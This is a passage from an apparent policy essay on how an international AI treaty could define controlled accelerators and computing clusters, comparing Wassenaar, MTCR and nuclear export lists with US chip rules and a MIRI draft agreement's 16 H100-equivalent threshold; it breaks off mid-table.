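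Computers have been on the list from the start, and the history of their limits is the closest precedent for an AI list. Until 2005, members measured a computer's speed by its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The American limit for national-security licensing rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, and officials raised it again as ordinary computers improved. One weaker American control began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a personal computer chip from the 1980s.

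The measure of computer performance used in American export controls became inadequate before the limits based on it did. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, explained that the measure could not distinguish cheap machines built from ordinary processors from the specialized supercomputers that mattered most for national security. This was partly because it counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could do very fast for video and sound. Counting those operations could overstate a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two.

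Officials considered simply counting processors, or adding memory and connection speeds to the formula. These ideas led to arguments over definitions or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. In December 2005 the members chose adjusted peak performance (APP) instead:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed on numbers of 64 bits or longer, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

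The members set the new hardware limit at 0.75 WT. American officials had based that number partly on what foreign buyers could already get, including Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts. The limit for the software and technology used to make computers was 0.04 WT, and software and technology above 0.1 WT counted as Sensitive. A stricter limit on know-how makes sense because someone who knows how to build fast computers can make many of them.

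The members raised the hardware limit in 2009 and several times after that, to 29 WT and then, by December 2022, to 70 WT. The limit was by then about 93 times the original figure, having doubled roughly every two and a half years. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers*, which follows the Wassenaar entries closely, still had 70 WT in its July 2025 revision.

The limit remains but does little to control AI chips. Under the formula, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a speed of zero. An accelerator that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers but has no 64-bit circuits therefore has an APP of 0 WT. If it could do 64-bit arithmetic at the same speed, its APP would be 300 or 900 WT, far over the limit. Leaving out short numbers was reasonable in 2005, since the weapons laboratories' simulations needed long ones, but AI training later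 turned out to work well with the short numbers that the members had dropped from the measure.

The formula also leaves out processors joined only by a local network, so a hall full of servers, each under 70 WT, never counts as a listed computer. A separate entry does cover some equipment for linking machines together. The list has an entry for "neural computers" with no speed threshold, but it defines them as devices whose hardware can alter the connections between their computing elements, which doesn't seem to fit a GPU running a neural network as software.

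The United States has since written separate limits for AI chips, which count short operations too.

The Wassenaar limits on computer performance rose because ordinary machines began to exceed them, and a limit that covered every office computer would have been useless. Raising an AI limit for the same reason could free chips that are still dangerous from control, since better training methods let people train more capable models on the same hardware. Negotiators would need to decide in advance whether revisions should follow the speed of ordinary computers or improvements in training methods. This choice has not arisen for the chemical schedules, because industry's demand for phosgene does not change how much of it an army needs.

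### Changing the list, or reading it differently

Members of these regimes change their lists by consensus, so one objection can stop a change. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar and the MTCR. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made already difficult decisions in the MTCR even harder. The MTCR annex of March 2024 is 82 pages long and marks a change in one entry, for a type of high-strength steel.

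The Wassenaar Arrangement still agrees on some changes to its control lists. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials, and the removal of certain temperature sensors, but names no computer entry. Agreement seems to have been much harder to reach on newer technology. In November 2025 the European Union for the first time added emerging technologies to its own list that the export regimes had not agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The regimes negotiate in private, so this is only indirect evidence of a deadlock and does not show who caused it.

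Members can also reinterpret the text without amending it, as the United States has done with large drones. The Reaper, an American military drone, can carry far more than 500 kg much farther than 300 km, which puts it in Category I. The United States had been proposing looser drone rules to its MTCR partners since 2017. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it acted alone in July 2020 and began treating selected Category I drones with top speeds under 800 km/h as Category II. The annex's definition of a Category I drone does not mention speed.

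On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't cover. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) reported that this would make it easier to export the Reaper and similar aircraft. An unnamed official predicted that the policy would put the United States ahead of Turkey and China as a supplier of drones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

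*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the change modest and argues for more radical reform. It says that supplying more capable American missiles and drones to selected countries is part of the solution to today's security problems, and that the presumption of denial stands in the way. This is a serious argument about drones, but it also shows how weak a tier is when each government interprets it for itself and a rival supplier is ready to make the sale. The market for AI accelerators is much larger than the one for Reapers, so the temptation to sell would be stronger.

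### How the three compare with the chemical schedules

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MTCR | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What defines a tier | Weapons risk, weighed against industrial use | Payload and range, or a part's place in the system | Whether makers designed the item for nuclear use | Technical limits and military importance |
| Duty in the strictest tier | Declaration, inspection and a ceiling on holdings | Strong presumption of denial | No sale unless the buyer accepts safeguards | License, with extra reporting and caution |
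| Who changes the list | Member states, through a treaty procedure | Partners, by consensus | Members, by consensus | Members, by consensus |
| Who applies it | Governments, with OPCW inspectors checking | Each exporting government | Each exporting government, with the IAEA inspecting buyers | Each exporting government |
| Does the list bind states? | Yes | No | No, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on nuclear exports | No |
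| Does it cover production at home? | Yes | No | No | No |

Companies face penalties under all four, because governments write the lists into national law. The four differ in what a government owes other governments. An MTCR partner that approves a Category I export does not break a treaty, and the guidelines leave the decision to its "sole and sovereign judgement".

### Which rules could carry over to AI

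The MTCR's trade-off between payload and range closely resembles the trade-off between speed and time in computing. The work a cluster can do is its speed multiplied by its running time, so a smaller cluster can finish the same training run if it runs for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 10,000 H100s about 116 days at full speed would take 5,000 H100s about 232 days. If a rule covered only planned runs, the owner of the smaller cluster could avoid it by promising to stop early. Under a trade-off rule, officials would calculate the largest run the cluster could complete in a fixed period and ignore the owner's schedule, just as MTCR officials ignore operating restrictions.

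Drafters of an AI treaty would need to choose a period over which to measure a cluster's capacity, because a cluster, unlike a missile, does not run out of fuel. For example, if a treaty covered any cluster able to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at peak speed, the threshold would be about 12,900 H100s. With a period of a year, it would fall to about 3,200. The longer period would cover many more ordinary businesses, and some of the clusters covered could not do such a run, since real clusters never run at peak speed for a whole year. The MTCR accepts a similar error when it assumes full tanks and a one-way flight.

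The Trigger List suits a different part of the problem, chip sales. A few companies make the most advanced accelerators, as a few countries once supplied most reactors, so the suppliers' governments could refuse to sell large numbers of them unless the buyer accepted monitoring. The condition could still apply after a buyer resold the chips. Governments could start with identical declarations, as the nuclear exporters did in 1974, and leave a treaty for later. They could also use the distinction between items made for nuclear use and dual-use items. Data-center accelerators would then carry the condition, and gaming cards would need review only when sold in bulk.

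The nuclear exporters had advantages that chip exporters lack. The IAEA already existed, and its inspectors could weigh and count nuclear material. AI has no such agency, and inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a cluster had computed. The right to take goods back would also achieve less, because a buyer could copy the models trained on the chips before the supplier recovered them.

Supply conditions also apply only to those who have to buy. The Trigger List places no safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states, and a version for chips would likewise let the countries that control the supply use their own accelerators without outside checks. Many of the largest clusters are in the United States, which designs most of the leading chips. To cover those clusters, a treaty would have to regulate what its members build and hold at home, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

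## Listing accelerators and the equipment that makes them

A treaty that attached conditions to chip sales, or limited the chips countries could hold at home, would have to define the chips it covered. The United States has already written such a definition for its export controls, which rank chips mainly by figures that manufacturers publish. A treaty body could use the same method without entering data centers.

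### Scoring a single chip

Training a neural network consists mostly of one step repeated many times: multiply two numbers and add a third. Total processing performance (TPP) combines how fast a chip does this with the length of the numbers it handles. The formula, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

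TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest number being multiplied.

An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure to define one H100-equivalent. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

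Wassenaar's older measure excludes operations on short numbers, but TPP counts them in proportion to their length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work with several lengths, its highest score counts. The formula excludes the higher speeds manufacturers advertise that depend on skipping zeros in the data.

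A designer could get under a TPP limit by dividing a large chip into smaller ones, so the American rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 measures 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19.4. If NVIDIA divided it into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit of 4,800, but would stay in the top tier because its density would be unchanged. If NVIDIA divided it into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside the rules, which list no processor below 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be expensive but possible.

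Two other measures are memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with the rest of the system, including other accelerators. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use both only for secondary checks, because they find them too complex and variable for a clear trigger. Interconnect bandwidth is also becoming a weaker sign of what a group of chips can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers trained models over links about a hundred times slower than earlier methods needed, with comparable results. The case for listing memory bandwidth is stronger, because it often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model.

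### The American tiers

Entry 3A090 of the US control list has three parts. The table gives the limits as the bureau published them in February 2025.

| Part | What it covers | Where exporters need a license |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Everywhere |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Three groups of countries that include China, with exceptions for some allies |
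| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter | Macau and a group of countries that includes China |

The worldwide requirement came from a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The older requirement for countries of concern did not depend on that rule. The entry was still in use in late August 2026, when a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile required applicants to state the total TPP of the chips they wanted to export.

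The memory entry excludes memory already packaged with a processor if processing is the package's main function. The finished accelerator then falls under the other two parts, so nobody needs two licenses for one product.

A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know the chips' TPP, and a customer could lie about it. The bureau therefore tells these factories to presume that any advanced processor belongs in the top tier. A designer the bureau has approved can rebut the presumption by certifying the chip's scores. Without that certification, the presumption no longer applies if the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate that number itself by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits per square millimeter. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and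 40 billion from 2029.

This presumption would suit a treaty well because inspectors can measure a piece of silicon and the burden of proof falls on the companies that know most about it.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022, the first version of the American entry covered only chips with a processing score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, so the company sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Both modified chips kept their full speed in the arithmetic that matters most for AI.

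A year later the bureau replaced the entry's old paragraph and its four subparagraphs with two simpler ones (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023). The new text dropped interconnect speed as a condition and relied on TPP and density, which brought the A800 and H800 into the top tier.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier starts for chips of modest density. Because the H20's TPP is above 1,600, NVIDIA also had to keep its density below 3.2. It reached about 2.9 by spreading little computing power over a die as large as the H100's. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and no limit applied to memory speed.

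In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter, without changing the list, that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. By August the government had agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the revenue.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that companies could sell NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 remains in the top tier, but officials now judge applications to export it from the United States to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The same applies to other chips already on sale in the United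 States with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Exporters must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Military users may not possess the chips or access them remotely. Cloud companies that receive the chips need the bureau's agreement to pass on model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the application. Like the nuclear suppliers' claim on anything derived from their goods, this condition extends the controls to what the equipment produces.

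The rule also caps the total TPP of each product sold to China at half the total sold to American customers. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. Unlike the fixed 1-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals, this cap rises with every sale in the United States, so it protects an American lead without limiting how much computing power China can accumulate.

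Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The new limit seems to track particular products more closely than any general trend. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a related 25% tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth in a set range. These ranges make little sense as a measure of danger, since a faster chip can fall outside them, and they serve mainly to describe the H200 without naming it.

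A treaty body would face the same pressures, and adding a buffer would not remove them. The lower American tier was already in effect a buffer beneath the main limit, and NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just outside it. Letting technical staff add a chip within weeks if its real performance is close to a listed chip's would probably help more. The letter about the H20 worked this way, but one government could send it without consulting others.

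### Gaming cards

The American entry exempts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Because the exemption depends partly on how a company markets its product, two chips with identical circuits could receive different treatment. Consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the top tier, but exporters can often use exceptions.

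NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, one third of the H100's. A hundred gaming cards just under the 4,800 limit would have about as much processing power as 30 H100s, but the chip list would cover none of them. A large training run would take longer on those cards than on 30 H100s because the links between gaming cards are slow.

The boundary matters more as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 48 RTX 4090s today would need 16 after one year and about two after three years. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

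Nobody can say with much confidence where a consumer exemption should end, because other researchers have mostly not studied the question. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of their analysis and say that further research is needed to establish whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

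A rule on bulk sales would need a realistic limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 4090s reach that level, so monitoring would cover a small computer shop's weekly order. A limit of 100 cards per buyer would spare almost every household and shop, though a determined buyer could split the purchase among several companies.

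### Chipmaking equipment as a precursor list

For accelerators, the closest equivalents of the precursors on the chemical schedules are the machines and materials that factories use to make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international register with three tiers:

- **Tier 1, manufacturing and design:** extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns with light; chip-design software; ion implanters and annealing equipment; inspection tools; and specialized lasers and optics.
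- **Tier 2, components and consumables:** the masks that carry the circuit patterns, very pure gases, light-sensitive coatings, and quartz and silicon carbide parts.
- **Tier 3, packaging:** machines that bond chips together, and equipment for making high-bandwidth memory and joining it to processors.

Companies would declare listed accelerators and the equipment that makes them, and would keep tamper-resistant records of transfers. Inspectors would visit suppliers and factories, and a company that broke the rules could lose access to the listed goods.

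Unlike the chemical schedules, these tiers sort items by type and do not carry different duties. The chemical guidelines would also rank the items differently. Packaging equipment for advanced accelerators would belong near the top because it is used near the end of the production chain and has fairly specialized uses, like the precursor used in the last step of making a nerve agent. The pure gases and coatings are used to make chips of all kinds, including those in cars and phones, so they fit a lighter tier like Schedule 3. EUV machines are harder to place because they are also used to make phone processors, but the machines are so few and so large that strict duties would affect only a handful of factories.

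Chip-design software does not belong on the same register as the machines. Like model weights, it can be copied, so a record of transfers would show only the copies that people chose to declare.

The entries also need clearer wording, since "advanced" ion implanters could mean almost anything. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a distributor's extract from the US control list, is more precise. One entry covers machines designed to grow layers of materials other than silicon with a thickness that varies by less than 2.5%. An engineer can test whether a machine meets that limit, and the entry will also cover machines from companies founded later.

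The best argument for an equipment list is that there are few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes EUV machines, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and nobody matches the scale of TSMC's advanced packaging. They judge that governments could halt the production of new accelerators if necessary, and that a secret factory for the most advanced chips is not feasible today. If less capable chips eventually became enough to build dangerous systems, secret factories would be easier to build and tracking the machines would help more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect small hidden data centers to defeat inspectors sooner than hidden factories would. An equipment list would therefore do little about chips that people already own.

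### Doing without a list of chips

Scher and colleagues doubt that a list can separate AI chips from other advanced chips, because "there isn't a bright line" between them. Their draft agreement requires monitoring for any group of chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI and whose combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Under this rule, 48 RTX 4090s in one building would need monitoring, though a single card would not.

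This deals with gaming cards better than the American exemption does, and it removes the incentive to design a chip just under a limit, since slower chips count for less. But the draft still needs a definition of an AI chip, because it requires governments to track every new one from the factory until someone installs it, and a factory has to know which products to track before anyone has assembled them into a group. The draft leaves the precise definition to an annex that nobody has written. In the meantime, it describes AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, possibly along with others that people could repurpose.

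The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Members could normally expect approval to sell each other AI chips, but sales of chipmaking machines would need unanimous approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The missile regime also applies its strictest rules to factories.

The two approaches could work together. Chip factories and exporters would use a list based on TPP and density, with the transistor count as a check, because they handle chips one product at a time. Owners would count all the chips they hold, listed or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines lists with quantities, but an AI treaty would have to make owners add up different chips by performance, and the Convention has no similar requirement for chemicals.

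## Defining a covered cluster

A treaty has to define which groups of chips it covers, as well as which types, because a single accelerator is too slow to train a large model. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, calculate that one H100 would need about 32 years to reach that limit, while 10,000 would need a little over a day.

### Why connection matters

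A simple count of chips would treat a thousand accelerators in one hall the same as a thousand scattered workstations, although the accelerators can finish training jobs that the workstations can't. Developers train a large model by dividing the data or the model among many chips, which exchange results and adjust the weights before starting the next step. A run repeats this many times, so chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Newer training methods are narrowing the gap between the two groups.

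A treaty that listed large data centers instead of chips would mostly cover buildings without any AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centers use goes to work other than AI. Electricity use is also a poor guide to where the chips are, because a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts.

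Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips themselves, starting at the factory, though they think an agreement would also benefit from monitoring data-center construction. A cluster definition can combine the two approaches by counting chips and adding up their speeds, with location and connections determining which chips to add together.

### The 16-chip definition

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers any group of AI chips that exceeds either of two limits:

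- **Computing capacity:** 16 H100-equivalents, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184.
- **Accelerator memory:** 1,280 GB, which is what 16 H100s have at 80 GB each.

Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their separate servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job.

Scher and colleagues consider a chip's speed more important than its memory. They added the memory limit to hinder illegal training spread over many small sites, but don't explain how it would. The likely reason is that a site with slow links to the others has to hold its own copy of the model, or a large part of it, so its memory limits the size of model it can help train. If each weight takes 2 bytes, 1,280 GB holds at most 640 billion weights, and training needs several times more memory than the weights alone.

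Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory limit. This matters for chips such as NVIDIA's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. The memory limit would cover a group of ten H200s, while a limit on speed alone would allow 16.

The 25 Gbit/s figure is meant to protect ordinary users, since internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. The same-job condition covers sites that cooperate over slower links. It is much harder to check than link speed, which an inspector can read from the equipment, because the owner of two sites can start or stop a joint job within minutes.

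The draft does not define "physically co-located", although one of its examples is three servers in the same building. Coverage also does not depend on who owns the chips. If three startups each put an eight-chip H100 server in the same rented hall, the hall contains 24 H100-equivalents and the treaty covers it, though no startup can use the others' machines. Whoever controls the hall could connect the servers with a few cables, which is a reason to cover it even though this seems harsh on the startups. A rule based on ownership would be fairer to them but easier to evade, because one buyer could register several companies.

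### Where the number 16 comes from

An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training with the chips doing useful work half the time, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. The draft requires developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the reporting limit in about a week, but they consider the higher limit "somewhat impractical" to reach with so few chips.

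That argument is weaker for post-training. The draft also bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of existing models, and 16 H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days. To make such a run take two years, negotiators would have to lower the cluster limit to about 1.6 H100-equivalents, or five RTX 4090 gaming cards. Enforcing that limit would require monitoring people's homes.

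Cost was another reason for choosing 16. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, though a university department or a small company might.

Scher and colleagues also think that investigators could easily find sites with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

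Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They find that satellites can reliably spot sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such sites draw around 10 MW and need unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

The evidence on satellites comes from a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may be better at detecting them. Even so, for clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, a treaty would depend mainly on sales records, honest reporting and informants. The limit of 16 may be right for safety, but nobody has shown that governments could enforce it.

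The limit would also need regular revision. To keep pace with training methods that need about two-thirds less computation each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. Meanwhile, more people could afford large clusters as hardware gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so equipment that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $135,000 five years later.

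The draft deals with this partly by restricting research into more efficient training. It also lets the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. Scher and colleagues say the limit might need to drop to 8, the level that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls clearly safe.

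### Two definitions with higher limits

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. Pending a permanent definition from the Commerce Department, the order applied to machines in a single data center, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

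Under the order, a cluster had to meet all of those conditions, whereas in the MIRI draft any one kind of connection is enough. The order's limit was also far higher, at about 101,000 H100s if officials count 16-bit operations. The order did not specify the bit length of the numbers, so a company could also have read the limit as about 50,500 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic. TPP removes this ambiguity by taking bit length into account.

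The order's cluster limit was only loosely tied to the time a run would take. A cluster at the limit could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at full speed. A cluster a tenth that size could do it in about four months, but its owner would not have had to report it. The order separately required developers to report large training runs, but it relied on them to come forward. Scher and Thiergart think the order's threshold for a large data center was probably too high to track AI computing effectively, and they would add inspections to check companies' reports.

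*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which studies ways to check compliance and does not propose treaty text, counts a cluster as large-scale if a single entity controls it and it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips. The chips can be in many different places, so there is no need to decide what counts as one site.

Its authors explain why they did not set the limit lower or higher. A much lower limit might intrude on consumer hardware, and inspectors who rely on samples and estimates have difficulty telling small violations from measurement error. A much higher limit might miss future systems close to the frontier. They also avoid tying the limit to a particular chip, because today's industrial computing power may be in consumer products some years from now. They acknowledge that a dangerous model, once trained, might not need thousands of chips to do harm.

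"Thousands of high-end chips" is a sensible scope for a study, but a treaty would need a specific number. Someone would also have to decide each year which chips are high-end, and that decision could be worth billions of dollars to a chipmaker.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to six invented cases. It counts 16-bit operations under the executive order and treats "thousands" as at least 2,000 chips.

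| Case | MIRI draft | Executive Order 14110 | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers in one room | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Three such servers in one room | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One rack-scale server with 72 chips | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Two buildings with 60,000 H100s each, one owner, joined by fibre | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
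| Cloud region with 20,000 H100s, rented to many tenants | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Weather-forecasting supercomputer without AI accelerators | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Two H100 servers have exactly 16 chips and 1,280 GB of memory. The draft covers only groups above those limits, so the owner has no duties until a third server arrives. The limit matches the way companies sold H100s, in boxes of eight, but it suits newer chips less well. Each chip in NVIDIA's next-generation GB200 NVL72, a rack-scale server, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a box of eight chips that fast would match about 20 H100s and exceed the limit. A university laboratory that bought just one of these eight-chip servers would have to keep it in a declared facility.

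The complete rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues name it as an example of a covered cluster. On their assumptions, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 65 days. If runs of that size are dangerous, excluding the rack, as the other two definitions do, is a serious mistake. The rack would need almost 18 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a government worried only about the largest runs could safely ignore it.

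The executive order's limit applies to a single data center, which creates a loophole. Two buildings joined by fibre could together hold 120,000 H100s, which is over the limit, while each building alone stays under it. Companies already train across buildings. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models on chips in several data centers, although a typical large run at the time used only one or a few. The phrase "single data center" could be read to cover two halls on one campus, but a well-advised owner would argue that they are separate data centers.

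Each of these buildings is far over the MIRI draft's limit on its own, so the fibre would matter only for small sites. Suppose a company has 12 H100s in each of two offices. A 100 Gbit/s link makes them one covered cluster of 24. With a 10 Gbit/s link, they count separately unless they work on the same job. Treating the offices as one cluster may be a mistake if the company uses the faster link only for backups, though it could use that link for training at any time.

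A cloud region rented to many tenants is harder to judge. Each tenant might use only eight chips, too few for any large run, but the provider can give all 20,000 to one customer the next day. The MIRI draft is right to judge the site by what it can do, not by how tenants divide it. This would still affect tenants, since inspectors would need ways to check the work without seeing customers' data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers the region if "control" refers to the provider, but under its wording a provider could also say that its tenants control the chips they rent.

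The weather supercomputer is the clearest false positive under the MIRI draft. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a machine that uses ordinary processors to perform 10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers would have the same TPP as about 400 H100s. But some processors gain little speed when they switch to shorter numbers, so the machine may be much worse at AI training than those H100s.

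Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" in their list of examples. They recognize that military and intelligence agencies may have large machines that do no AI work, and they would let inspectors use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. A better definition might rate a machine by its peak speed on the low-precision numbers used in AI. Wassenaar negotiators counted only high-precision numbers, and their measure later missed AI chips. A treaty could avoid this error by reviewing which precisions it counts whenever training methods change.

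Each definition reflects its drafters' concerns. Biden's officials wanted to know where the few largest clusters were, and most of the gaps in the table were acceptable for that purpose. MIRI wants to stop a secret project by a determined government, so it accepts many false positives to avoid missing one such project.

### One low limit or several size classes

The MIRI draft sets one size threshold for clusters. Any cluster above it must be in a declared and monitored facility, whether it has 17 H100-equivalents or 170,000. Owners of smaller clusters can mostly do as they like, though they may not combine or rotate chips to avoid the rule. The draft does not cap cluster size, because it restricts training runs and lets the largest data centers continue to run existing models.

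The draft puts the heaviest duties on the smallest covered clusters. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of covered clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a shared, secure facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous because cloud customers already work that way. The chemical thresholds, by contrast, put the lightest duties on the smallest producers.

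The draft gives countries 120 days to register and gather all covered clusters. Scher and colleagues also describe a phased variant that starts with the largest clusters, which can train models fastest and are easiest to find. The table shows the schedule from their appendix and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft's two main limits.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
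|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Because most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, this schedule would cover most of the world's computing power within days. Scher and colleagues compare it to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They acknowledge that a slow schedule gives governments more time to hide chips. The last phase is the weakest because a cluster of 99 H100s could finish a run of the prohibited size in about four months, so its owner could complete six such runs before the two-year target.

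These phases only change when a duty begins, whereas size classes would change the duty itself and make it permanent. Some proposals already use a simple form of size classes, with two limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require licenses above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, and prohibit computing above 10^19, or about 10,000. Both of Anthony Aguirre's limits are ten times higher, so he would prohibit clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, the speed at which Biden's order required only a report.

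A fuller set of classes might look like the following table. It is an illustration and does not come from any published proposal.

| Size class | H100-equivalents | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Over 16, up to 1,000 | Register the chips and report large changes |
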